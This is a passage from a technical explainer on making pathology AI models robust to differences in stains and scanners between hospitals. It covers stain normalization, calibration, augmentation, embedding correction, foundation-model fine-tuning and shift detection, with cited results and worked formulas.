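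Schoenpflug and colleagues based their simulated stains, described earlier, on the same kind of separation.

Vahadane's method replaces the second and third steps with a search for the dye colours and amounts that best explain the image. Write the densities as a matrix V, with three rows and one column per pixel. The method looks for a matrix W of two dye colours and a matrix H of dye amounts that minimize

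½ · ‖V − W·H‖² + λ · Σ H

No entry in W or H may be negative, and each dye colour has a fixed length. The first term measures how badly the dyes reproduce the image. The second penalizes the total amount of dye, with a strength set by λ. The penalty favours sparse solutions, in which most pixels contain mainly one dye. This suits tissue in which nuclei take up mostly hematoxylin and their surroundings mostly eosin. To normalize the image, the software keeps the pattern of amounts in H and replaces the colours in W with the reference's.

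Neural networks can learn the change from examples instead. The best-known design, CycleGAN, trains one network to convert images from the new hospital into the reference style and another to convert them back. A third network tries to distinguish converted images from real reference images, and training continues until this third network mostly fails. The two sets of images don't have to show the same tissue. The return conversion must recover the original image, which discourages the networks from changing its content. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology* that CycleGAN can still change the shapes of cells, whereas Vahadane's method preserves structure.

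### Calibrate the scanner with a slide of known colours

All four methods match images to a reference that someone has chosen. Physical calibration instead corrects the scanner against a measured standard. A technician scans a special slide with patches of known colour, and software compares the scanner's values with the true ones to produce a colour profile, a set of rules for converting that scanner's colours into standard ones. The same profile applies to every slide, so the tissue on a slide can't distort the correction. But calibration doesn't correct differences in staining, so a pale slide will still look pale even on a perfectly calibrated scanner.

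Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, compared this approach with Macenko's method and CycleGAN. Their calibration slide, Sierra, comes from PathQA, where Salmon works. It has patches of stained biopolymer whose colours the manufacturer measured with a spectrophotometer.

The team trained a model to detect and grade prostate cancer on 3,651 biopsy slides from a Stockholm trial, all scanned on an Aperio machine. They tested it on slides from three hospitals, each with a different Hamamatsu scanner. They trained a separate version for each correction method and applied that method to both the training and test images. They set the decision thresholds on 100 other slides from the Karolinska hospital and used them unchanged everywhere. The table shows how well the model's grades agreed with pathologists' grades, measured by linearly weighted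 kappa.

| Hospital | Test slides | No correction | Physical calibration | Macenko | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 229 | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Aarhus | 72 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.368 |
| Stavanger | 860 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.281 | 0.623 |

Physical calibration was the only method that didn't reduce agreement anywhere, although its small gain at Aarhus could be due to chance. Macenko's method greatly improved agreement at Karolinska but seriously reduced it at Stavanger. CycleGAN did as well as calibration at Stavanger, where it had 368 slides to learn from, but scored below the uncorrected model at Aarhus, where it had only 30.

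At Stavanger, the AUC for detecting cancer was 0.982 without calibration and 0.976 with it, so calibration did not improve the ranking of slides. But at the fixed threshold, the model detected only 51.8% of the slides with cancer without calibration and 90.4% with it. Specificity, the share of benign slides classified as benign, fell from 99.7% to 95.9%. The invented ten-slide example showed the same pattern.

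The team then repeated the comparison with a classifier built on the foundation model UNI. Calibration raised kappa from 0.739 to 0.760 at Karolinska, from 0.424 to 0.459 at Aarhus and from 0.547 to 0.670 at Stavanger. Only the change at Stavanger was statistically significant. The reported rates imply that false alarms there fell from 201 to 93 among 609 benign slides, but missed cancers rose from 8 to 22 among 251 slides with cancer. A clinic that uses the model to decide which slides a pathologist can skip might therefore prefer the uncalibrated version, despite its lower kappa.

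The experiment covers four scanners from two manufacturers. Local pathologists graded the Aarhus and Stavanger slides, so some of the disagreement there reflects grading habits rather than colour. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test slides and don't include the variation between training runs. Ji and colleagues also tried the Aperio scanner's built-in colour profile, which gave worse results than no correction. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a built-in profile is good enough.

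### How normalization goes wrong

If the reference is unusually pale or contains few nuclei, the software will push every slide towards a colour balance that the model has rarely seen. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* warns that extreme staining or exposure can also cause over-correction and artifacts. Normalization can fail even with a representative reference. Ji and colleagues estimated theirs for Macenko's method from 2,000 tiles sampled across the training slides, and normalization still did harm at Stavanger.

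The estimate of the slide's own dyes can fail too. Macenko's method assumes that the main differences in colour come from hematoxylin and eosin. On a slide with a lot of blood, it may treat the colour of blood as one of the dyes. On a slide with little tissue and almost no nuclei, it may identify slightly darker eosin as hematoxylin and turn pink tissue blue. *A High-Performance System for Robust Stain Normalization of Whole-Slide Images in Histopathology* (Anghel, Stanisavljevic and colleagues, 2019) reports that stain spots and dirt can also spoil the estimate. Schoenpflug and colleagues had to adjust their tile filters by hand for a few slides with blood or other unusual colours, until the estimated dyes looked right. A clinic that processes hundreds of slides a day needs an automatic way to catch these cases.

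Colour correction also leaves other differences between laboratories in place. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* lists optics, resolution, compression and the scanner's own image processing among the differences that colour correction doesn't address. For example, a blurred nucleus stays blurred after its colour changes. As described earlier, probes can still identify the hospital from normalized images.

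Generative networks can invent detail. When Lin and colleagues used CycleGAN to match one batch of lung cancer slides to another, the nuclei came out larger and more varied in shape. Pathologists treat large, irregular nuclei as a sign of malignancy, so this error could change a diagnosis even though the image looks convincing.

Simpler methods can also affect what software detects. Chattoraj and colleagues ran a nucleus detector on colorectal tiles before and after normalization. The detections matched for 84% of nuclei after Reinhard's method and 88% after Macenko's. Neither method moves pixels, so the mismatches must come from the detector's response to the new colours. The team's own network, SemaNorm, reached 94%. It is trained to undo artificial stain changes, with penalties for altering the nuclei or the image's embedding.

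Some colour differences are evidence of disease. Cancer cells often have darker nuclei because they contain more DNA, which takes up more hematoxylin. If a tumour makes one slide's nuclei twice as dark as another's, scaling both slides to the same hematoxylin intensity will remove the difference. Normalizing each tile separately can also remove such differences within a slide. Wölflein and colleagues found no consistent difference in performance between normalizing whole slides and single tiles, but they tested slide-level predictions, which may not depend on a few dark cells.

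### Does it still help with a foundation model?

Normalization can greatly improve the accuracy of networks trained from scratch. Chattoraj and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on the official CAMELYON17-WILDS split. Its accuracy at the test hospital was 78.1% without normalization, 83.2% with Reinhard's method, 85.7% with Macenko's and 91.6% with SemaNorm. They deliberately chose a network that is sensitive to stain. Each figure is also an average of only three runs, on a dataset where results vary widely with the random seed.

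Wölflein and colleagues ran the largest test of normalization with pretrained networks. They trained more than 10,000 models in all and compared 14 feature extractors on nine slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations. For each extractor, they trained 45 pairs of models, with only one model in each pair using Macenko normalization, and compared the models' AUCs on resampled test sets of slides from outside the training data. The 95% interval for the difference included zero for every extractor, even those trained only on everyday photographs.

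This result doesn't contradict the improvement Ji and colleagues found with UNI, because Wölflein and colleagues measured only AUC. In the prostate study, calibration made the conventional model's threshold work at Stavanger but barely changed its AUC.

Other comparisons point in both directions. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested tile classifiers built on three foundation models in three out-of-distribution settings.

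| Foundation model | Setting 1, without / with | Setting 2, without / with | Setting 3, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 89.7% / 89.2% | 81.6% / 82.6% | 72.2% / 58.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 71.6% / 73.0% | 69.0% / 69.1% | 52.1% / 63.9% |
| Virchow | 78.1% / 87.9% | 80.1% / 82.0% | 52.6% / 57.2% |

The researchers correctly conclude that normalization does not close the performance gap, but accuracy rose in seven of the nine comparisons. In the third setting, the same correction lowered UNI's accuracy by 13 points and raised Prov-GigaPath's by 12.

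Some of the disagreement depends on the model's training data. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model* (2025) tested models trained on images and text, using 18,000 colorectal tiles with Macenko normalization and 18,000 without. Performance was 2% to 12% lower on the unnormalized tiles. The researchers attribute this to training data that were mostly normalized, which would make the unnormalized tiles less familiar to the models. By the same reasoning, normalization could harm a model trained on raw images.

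Whether normalization helps also depends on the task. In *NucFuseRank* (2026), a network that outlines individual nuclei scored 48.10% on average without normalization and 47.49% with it. The score improved on three datasets, fell on four and stayed about the same on three. The experiment also added random stain changes during training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

*Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) helps explain why the benefits are uneven. Macenko normalization made embeddings less specific to individual slides, by 5.5% for CONCH and 20.5% for PLIP, but it also made them somewhat less specific to the disease. Whether normalization helps a classifier depends on which effect matters more for its task.

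Lin and colleagues report the most discouraging result. They used tissue from 154 patients to predict whether early lung cancer would spread to the brain. One laboratory cut and stained two sets of slides from the same tissue blocks about eight months apart. A network trained on the first batch had an AUC of 0.81 on new patients from that batch, but only 0.53 on the same patients' slides from the second. Vahadane's method raised these AUCs to 0.96 and 0.60, and CycleGAN raised them to 0.93 and 0.61. Neither cross-batch result was significantly better than chance. Training on the second batch, using Macenko's or Reinhard's method, or switching to Prov-GigaPath did not solve the problem.

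Lin and colleagues attribute the result to staining differences that normalization failed to remove. But each test used only 36 patients, so the network may instead have learned features peculiar to one batch and never found a reliable sign of future metastasis. Pathologists can do little better than guess at this task. The result is a warning about subtle predictions from small datasets, and is less relevant to tasks such as finding a visible tumour.

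Combining methods helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, the paper that introduced PathoROB, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested stain normalization together with batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings to reduce differences between hospitals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, performance still dropped across medical centers with both methods.

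Chai and colleagues note that many developers now skip normalization because of the computation it requires and its practical difficulties. But in their study of soft-tissue tumours, classifiers trained without normalization on slides from one hospital lost accuracy on slides stained at 74 institutions. Average accuracy per diagnosis fell from 93.9% to 84.2% with UNI-v2, and from 82.1% to 46.6% with a conventional network. Foundation models reduce the need for colour correction, but developers still have to test whether a particular model benefits from it.

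### Checks to run before adopting a method

Normalization changes the model's input, so a hospital should validate the two together, as a single product. These checks cover the failures described above:

1. **Match the training data.** Ask whether the foundation model and the classifier learned from raw or normalized images. If the developer adds normalization, it should retrain the classifier on normalized images and use the same software version and reference in the clinic.
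2. **Change the reference.** Run the same slides with several plausible references and count the decisions that change. If the choice of reference alters many diagnoses, the method has added a new source of error.
3. **Include difficult slides.** Test small biopsies, heavy bleeding, pigment, ink and folds. Record the estimated dye colours for every slide and set limits based on slides that a person has checked. When an estimate falls outside them, the software should send the slide to a pathologist instead of recolouring it.
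4. **Look for changes in the tissue.** Show pathologists the original and normalized images side by side, and compare the number, size and darkness of the nuclei. This matters most for generative networks, whose mistakes can look like real cells.
5. **Compare decisions with and without normalization.** Run the rescanning and new-hospital tests described earlier both ways, at the clinic's own threshold. Include slides from the original hospital too, because a method that helps at the new site may do harm at the old one.
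6. **Repeat physical calibration.** Ji and colleagues give the life of a Sierra slide as 100 uses or 12 months. A hospital should also recalibrate after a repair or software update, and rerun a fixed set of slides to see whether any decisions have changed.

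## Train or adjust the model to ignore the laboratory

Even after stain normalization, a model can still use differences between hospitals' images to make its predictions. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested tumour classifiers trained on foundation models' embeddings of lymph node tiles, with hospital and diagnosis completely linked in the training data. Even after normalization with Reinhard's method, several classifiers had an AUC close to zero, meaning that they ranked nearly every tumour tile below nearly every normal one. The alternative is to change the model so that its predictions depend less on the laboratory.

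A developer who trains the whole network can vary its training images or penalize it for using information about which laboratory an image came from. If the developer has only a foundation model's embeddings, the options are to correct them or change how the final classifier learns from them. Changing how the foundation model produces the embeddings requires its weights.

### Vary the stain during training

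Stain augmentation randomly changes the colours of each training image but keeps its label, so the network can't rely on one shade. A common version separates the two dyes, changes the amount of each at random and rebuilds the image. The pixel in the normalization example had 0.3 units of hematoxylin and 0.6 of eosin. With 20% more hematoxylin and 20% less eosin, its colour changes from (200, 120, 180) to (196, 129, 182). The changes are different each time the image is used in training. The method needs no site labels or slides from other hospitals, and it adds no step in the clinic.

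The standard reference is still *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019), by Tellez, Litjens and colleagues. They trained 760 small networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on nine sets of slides with visibly different stains, covering four tasks. Without normalization, networks trained with random changes in shape, blur, brightness and contrast had an average AUC of 0.716 on these sets. Adding slight random changes to the dyes raised it to 0.949. On lymph nodes from Utrecht, AUC rose from 0.177 to 0.968. Colour augmentation reduced performance on the original hospital's slides by less than 1%, and the best combination overall used no normalization.

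The developer has to guess how much stains will vary, and Tellez and colleagues chose their ranges by eye. The method works only if the altered training images cover the colours of the new hospital's slides.

Vanea, Džigurski and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping cell-to-tissue graphs across human placenta histology whole slide images*, trained a network to classify placental cells using slides from one institute and tested it at two others. They repeated this with each of the three institutes, in Estonia, Israel and the United States, as the training site. The average AUC at the unfamiliar institutes was 0.690 without augmentation and 0.841 with it, while AUC at the training institute was about 0.97 either way. They switched every kind of augmentation on or off together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stain changes.

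The AUC still fell by more than a tenth at the new institutes. Vanea and colleagues then trained on data from two institutes plus 1,691 labelled images from the third, and accuracy was between 83% and 88% at all three. A hospital that can label a few of its own slides may therefore gain more from doing so than from further augmentation.

Augmentation is less convenient with a foundation model. Developers usually calculate each tile's embedding once and store it, but every new colour variation requires running the large model again.

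### Penalize the network for using the site

Augmentation covers only the differences that a developer thinks to simulate. If the training slides come from several sites, the developer can instead use the site labels to find which features vary from site to site.

Adversarial training does this with a second network, which tries to name the site from the first network's internal features. The second network learns to get better at the task, while the first learns to make it harder. In simplified form, each step changes the first network's weights θ by

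θ ← θ − λ · ∂L_diagnosis/∂θ + α · λ′ · ∂L_site/∂θ

L_diagnosis and L_site are the errors in predicting the diagnosis and the site, λ and λ′ set the step sizes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign reduces diagnostic errors, and the plus sign increases site errors.

In *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*, Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2019) treated each slide as if it came from a different laboratory, so they could use adversarial training even when all the training slides came from one. They tested a detector of dividing cells on slides from two other laboratories, and adversarial training combined with random colour changes (augmentation) gave the best F1 score, 0.609. In a second task, outlining nuclei in organs not seen in training, adversarial training improved results when combined with stain normalization but worsened them when combined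 with augmentation. Each result is an average of only three runs.

Three other methods use site labels without a second network. In each, R_s is the average error at training hospital s.

- **CORAL** penalizes differences between hospitals in the mean and covariance of the embeddings. For hospitals a and b, the penalty is ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖².
- **Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** looks for features that allow one final classifier to be the best choice at every hospital. It adds λ · ‖∂R_s/∂w‖² for each hospital, where w multiplies the classifier's output and equals 1. The penalty is zero if changing w slightly would not reduce the error at any hospital.
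- **Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO)** minimizes the largest R_s instead of the average, so the hospital with the worst results gets the most weight.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on CAMELYON17-WILDS, with ten runs of each.

| Training method | Mean accuracy at the test hospital | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 6.4 points |
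| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 points |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 points |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 points |

CORAL, IRM and group DRO did not improve on ordinary training. CORAL scored 10.8 points lower, a difference more than three times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. Group DRO's difference could easily be due to chance, and IRM's is borderline.

One likely reason is that the network already did well at all three training hospitals, so the penalties had little to correct. In the earlier example, irregular nuclei and blueness predicted tumour equally well at every training hospital, so none of these methods would have discouraged the network from relying on blueness. Site labels can reveal only differences among the training sites, and there are few such differences among three hospitals.

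### Correct the finished embeddings

A developer who can't retrain the foundation model can still adjust its output. ComBat, a method from genetics, estimates how each site shifts and stretches every number in the embedding, then reverses the change. In its simplest form, for number j in the embedding of slide i from site s,

corrected value = (x_ij − α_j − γ_sj) / δ_sj + α_j

Here α_j is the overall average, γ_sj is the site's shift and δ_sj is the site's spread relative to the usual spread. Suppose a number averages 2.0 overall but 2.6 at one hospital, where it also varies 1.5 times as much. A value of 3.2 from that hospital becomes (3.2 − 2.6) / 1.5 + 2.0 = 2.4. Estimates from a site with few slides are unreliable, so ComBat moves them towards the typical shift and spread for that site's other numbers.

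ComBat takes little computation and needs only the embeddings and a record of each slide's site. But a new hospital has to collect a batch of slides before anyone can estimate its correction, and a new scanner requires a new estimate. ComBat also adjusts each number in the embedding separately, so a classifier may still identify the site from how several numbers vary together.

*Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* calls the approach promising for slides from multiple sources but says it needs more validation in different clinical settings. In the PathoROB study, Kömen and colleagues found that choosing a more robust foundation model and correcting it afterwards considerably reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues,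 2026) describes the improvements from such corrections so far as generally limited.

A small trainable network can correct the embeddings more flexibly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) adds one after the frozen foundation model and trains it adversarially. Hospitals became much harder to identify from the adjusted embeddings, while disease classification was as accurate as before or better.

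### Train the classifier on matched scans

Site labels only identify which slides come from the same place. Two scans of one slide are much more informative, because any difference between their embeddings comes from the scanning, not the tissue. A developer can therefore train a model to treat the two scans alike without knowing the diagnosis.

An early attempt showed that matching embeddings across scanners is not enough. In *Mind the Gap*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) used the 44 canine skin cancer slides described earlier. They first trained a network to give matching tiles from three scanners similar embeddings, then to outline tumours on one scanner's images. The first stage brought the embeddings closer together, even for two scanners left out of training, but overlap with the correct outlines on those two scanners rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 and from 0.84 to 0.85. Scanner differences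 partly returned during the second stage, when nothing in the training discouraged them.

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* describes ScanGen, which trains for the diagnosis and for agreement between scanners at the same time. The foundation model stays frozen. A small network placed after it transforms the embeddings, and a classifier uses the result to predict EGFR mutations in lung cancer. For specimens m and n and scanners 1 and 2, ScanGen adds the penalty

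(1 − α) · d(m₁, m₂)² + α · max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))²

where d is the cosine distance between two transformed embeddings, which is 0 if they point in the same direction. The first term pulls together two scans of one specimen. The second pushes apart different specimens from one scanner until their distance reaches r. Without it, the network could satisfy the first term by giving every specimen the same embedding.

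Let α = 0.2 and r = 1. If two scans of one specimen are 0.3 apart and scans of two specimens from one scanner are 0.2 apart, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.20. If training changes these distances to 0.1 and 0.7, the penalty falls to 0.03.

The researchers trained this part on 54 specimens scanned on several machines and tested the result on 224 others. The table shows the coefficient of variation of each specimen's predictions across six scanners and the AUC for predicting the mutation.

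| Foundation model | Variation, without / with ScanGen | AUC, without / with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 / 0.121 | 0.738 / 0.768 |
| Virchow | 0.443 / 0.206 | 0.744 / 0.758 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 / 0.215 | 0.821 / 0.835 |
| UNI | 0.401 / 0.318 | 0.733 / 0.744 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 / 0.414 | 0.736 / 0.770 |

Variation fell by between 8% and 69%, and AUC rose slightly for every model. However, the training and test specimens in this table came from the same six scanners, so the results don't show how well ScanGen works on a seventh scanner. When the researchers trained with only three scanners, variation across all six still fell by 27%. The benefit levelled off at five scanners. Two similar Aperio scanners often appeared together in the least successful combinations, so a developer with a limited budget should choose dissimilar scanners.

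The coefficient is an imperfect measure because the researchers calculated it from log-odds and divided by their mean. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, so a model can lower the coefficient by moving its average prediction further from zero, even if the gap between scanners stays the same.

Henriksen and colleagues went further and penalized differences in the final score as well as in the embeddings:

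total loss = task loss + w · (embedding loss + score loss)

The score loss is the squared difference between the predictions for two scans of the same slide. The team tested eight foundation models on predicting survival and predicting lymph node spread in colorectal cancer. The study used 27,042 whole-slide images from 6,155 patients.

The training slides for survival prediction came from two scanners. The test patients came from a British trial. Each had one slide scanned on five machines in Norway, and most had a second slide stained and scanned in Britain. Without the extra losses, two images of the same patient's tumour received the same yes-or-no prediction 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the foundation model. With them, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight models. The training data included no slides from three of the Norwegian scanners, but the team had used slides from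 all five to select its models.

Accuracy also improved, most clearly for lymph node spread. With Virchow2, AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement from 80% to 97%. That test used only scanners seen in training.

Henriksen and colleagues then used each penalty alone. The embedding loss helped modestly and inconsistently, while the score loss produced most of the gain in robustness. They think this is because the later layers can amplify small technical differences that remain in the embeddings if those differences help reduce the task loss. This fits the disappointing result from the canine slides. Using both losses improved accuracy most consistently.

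As the weight w increased, robustness kept improving but accuracy eventually fell. The best value ranged from 7.5 to 150 across models and tasks, so a developer needs separate slides to choose it. The method also requires two scans of nearly every training slide, although clinical use requires only one scan per slide.

### Fine-tune the foundation model itself

These methods produce one robust classifier at a time. Changing the foundation model instead can benefit every tool built on it. SPECTRA, published in November 2026, does this with the public PLISM images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes the full method and tests it on seven foundation models.

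Each training step uses two combinations of stain and scanner and the same 900 tissue locations in both. The model receives a tile from the first combination and has to find the matching tile among all 900 from the second. The basic loss for one tile is

loss = −log( exp(s_match / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ) )

Here s_j is the cosine similarity between the tile's embedding and that of candidate j, s_match is the similarity to the correct candidate, and τ is 0.07. With three candidates, if the correct one has a similarity of 0.80 and the others 0.60 and 0.50, the fraction is 0.93 and the loss is 0.07. If the 0.60 rises to 0.85, a wrong candidate is the closest, the fraction drops to 0.33 and the loss rises to 1.12. Since all the candidates have the same stain and scanner, the model can't use those to identify the correct one and has to use the tissue.

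SPECTRA leaves the original weights unchanged during training and trains small additions called LoRA adapters, which have 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model. It then merges the adapters into the weights, so the finished model needs no extra computation to run. The best versions needed only 100 to 200 training steps.

PathoROB's robustness index measures whether disease or hospital has more influence on a tile's nearest neighbours. The index rose for all seven models, with gains ranging from 0.048 for Virchow2, which was already fairly robust, to 0.366 for Phikon-v2.

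That result is slightly optimistic because the developers also used PathoROB to decide which training step to keep. But that choice can't explain most of the gain, because in a separate experiment with different batch settings, Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.80 to 0.82 after 750 steps, compared with 0.47 before fine-tuning.

The developers also held out two scanners and three stains from PLISM. The model had to match a tile to its counterpart among 256 candidates, always with combinations of stain and scanner absent from training. The success rate rose from 75–98% to over 99% for matches between scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% for matches between stains. But the tiles showed the same tissue locations as the training images, so the test measures how well SPECTRA handles a new appearance of tissue already seen in training. PathoROB is better evidence for new patients and hospitals.

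A higher index is useful only if the diagnostic tools improve too. Across 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations, every model's average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038 but remained below 0.70. However, for predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer, the task that ScanGen improved, AUC fell for six of the seven models, by up to 0.033.

Calibration worsened on average for four models, and for three of them the change was larger than the variation between training runs. The most extreme case was UNI2-h on a small breast cancer dataset, where the expected calibration error rose from 8.4% to 23.4% even though classification improved. That dataset has only 132 test images, so the exact figure is unreliable. Much of the average increase in calibration error came from another small breast dataset, and without it average calibration worsened for only two models. Developers who switch to a fine-tuned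 foundation model should still retrain the classifier, recalibrate it and reset its threshold.

A separate team reported similar gains in July 2026 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The average robustness index across ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Five of the ten also appear in the SPECTRA study.

| Foundation model | Index before fine-tuning | After SPECTRA | After the July method |
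|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

The improvement is more likely to be real because two teams reached such similar values. Four of the five models end up close to 0.91, although they started far apart. Phikon, the older version of Phikon-v2, improved much less under the July method. Its index on the Camelyon tiles was still only 0.244, so fine-tuning does not work well for every model.

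The July paper reports no trade-off between robustness and performance, which is true of its overall rankings, but some individual scores fell. Calibration error rose for five of the ten models and fell for the other five. For UNI2-h, it fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, whereas SPECTRA made the same model's calibration worse. Making a model more robust therefore probably doesn't have to worsen its calibration. The reason for the difference is unclear because the July paper doesn't specify its loss function or training images. The team released two of its fine-tuned models, but outsiders can't apply the method to other models.

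### When removing the site also removes the disease

All these methods assume that differences between sites are technical. If the sites also treat different kinds of patients, some of the differences come from disease. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* describes separating technical differences from disease-related ones as a continuing difficulty for batch correction.

ComBat shows the problem clearly. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and the laboratory has no effect on it. Hospital A and hospital B supply 100 slides each, of which 80% contain tumour at A and 20% at B. The number averages 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B, and ComBat mistakes this difference for a site effect. After it moves both averages to 0.5, the values are:

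| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 1 | 0.7 |
| Normal, hospital A | 0 | −0.3 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | 1.3 |
| Normal, hospital B | 0 | 0.3 |

The gap between a tumour slide from laboratory A and a normal slide from laboratory B has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If A supplied only tumour slides and B only normal ones, the gap would disappear, along with all the evidence of disease.

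Adversarial training has the same weakness. If it succeeded completely, the embeddings from every hospital would have the same distribution, and a classifier using them would flag the same share of slides everywhere. Suppose half the slides at one hospital contain tumour and a tenth at another. A classifier that flags 30% at both must be wrong on at least 20% of the slides at each, and no other share gives a lower average error. Lafarge and colleagues also warn that if the site-recognizing network is given too large an area of tissue, it may pick out features of the disease, which training then removes.

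The usual remedy is to compare tumours only with tumours and normal tissue only with normal tissue. ComBat can do this if it is given the diagnoses, and in the example above it would correctly find no site effect. This fails when no diagnosis occurs at more than one site. Using the diagnoses can also contaminate a test. *Multicenter development and validation of a serum microRNA–based diagnostic model*, a study of a blood test for breast cancer, corrected the training and test samples together using their diagnoses. The researchers acknowledge that the test labels influenced the correction and may have inflated the results. A clinic could not repeat that procedure, because it doesn't know a new patient's diagnosis. A fair test estimates the correction from separate labelled slides and then leaves it fixed.

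Matched scans avoid confusing differences between hospitals with differences between patients, but training on them can still teach a model to discard evidence. If one scanner blurs the texture of a nucleus, the easiest way for the model to match the embeddings of the blurred and sharp scans may be to ignore texture in both. Wilm and colleagues suspect that some scanner characteristics, such as contrast or sharpness, help a network find tumours. Matched stains add another risk because SPECTRA treats neighbouring sections as identical, although they contain slightly different cells.

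SPECTRA's results may show such a loss. On a dataset of tiles from 32 TCGA cancer types, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The SPECTRA paper offers two explanations. The original models may have used hospitals as a shortcut to the cancer type, in which case the lower score better reflects how well the models recognize cancer types, or fine-tuning may have removed useful information about the tissue. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. In one of the 38 slide-level tasks, predicting the grade of squamous lung cancer, AUC also fell for all seven models, by 0.016 to 0.085. Grade depends partly on the appearance of nuclei, so the models may have lost useful information about the tissue. But all seven were tested on the same patients, and an unusual sample could have affected them all.

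To check whether fine-tuning removed a shortcut or useful information, a developer can train classifiers on the embeddings from before and after fine-tuning, first with standard cross-validation and then with each hospital's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. If the original model is better only when hospitals appear in both sets, its advantage probably came from a shortcut. If it is still better when the hospitals are kept separate, fine-tuning has probably removed something useful, and the developer should use a weaker adjustment or keep the original model for that task.

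## Detect that the incoming images have changed

Robust training reduces the risk from new stains and scanners, but a hospital may still receive images unlike any that the developer used. It usually has no confirmed diagnosis at hand to check each new score. It does have the images, so it can test whether they have changed. The test needs a reference set, such as the images used to validate the model, and a batch of new images. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) frame the task as a choice between two hypotheses:

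H₀: P_ref(X) = P_new(X)  H₁: P_ref(X) ≠ P_new(X)

Software measures the difference between the two sets of images and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The same calculation can compare two hospitals once or successive batches at one hospital. It can't detect a pure concept shift, such as pathologists starting to grade the same images differently, because the distribution of images, P(X), stays the same.

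Checking each image separately can miss a change in the batch as a whole. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) tested this on handwritten digits, using a detector set to accept 95% of ordinary images. When the classifier had never seen a five in training, the detector flagged 80% of the fives. When the training data included all ten digits and the new batch contained only fives, it flagged 4%, no more than its false alarm rate, because each five was familiar and only the batch was unusual. Similarly, a single pale slide may be ordinary, but a week of only pale slides suggests a problem in the laboratory.

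### Choose what to compare

Pixel statistics, such as average colour, amount of dye or sharpness, are easy to calculate and interpret. If the amount of hematoxylin suddenly falls, a technician knows to check the staining. But a few averages can miss changes in texture, and Jahanifar and colleagues recommend comparing a network's features instead of raw pixel values.

The choice of network matters because a classifier trained to recognize tumours may discard traces of the scanner that don't help with that task. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found that networks trained without labels were better at detecting subtle changes in radiology and eye images. Many pathology foundation models are trained this way, and a hospital that uses one already calculates its embeddings. A foundation model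 fine-tuned to ignore stains and scanners is a poor choice because it has lost the information the detector needs.

The simplest option is to test for changes in the diagnostic model's own scores. These respond directly to a change in how common the disease is, but they can miss a change of scanner. In batches of 250 breast X-ray exams, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner changes from the scores, compared with at least 80% from the embeddings of trained networks. The embeddings were worse at detecting changes in disease frequency, so a hospital should test both scores and embeddings.

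### Measure the difference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number at a time, such as the score or the average blueness of each slide. Let F(z) be the share of slides with a value of z or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max over z of | F_ref(z) − F_new(z) |

If 60% of the reference slides but 75% of the new ones score below 0.2, and the gap is no larger at any other score, D is 0.15. With 200 slides in each set, that difference is significant at the 5% level because D is above about 0.136. With 50 slides in each set, D would have to be above about 0.27.

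An embedding contains many numbers, and testing each one gives many chances of a false alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,024 numbers and a significance level of 0.05, detecting a shift requires at least one p-value below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. Separate tests also miss changes in how the numbers vary together.

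Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It first converts the distance between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / σ )

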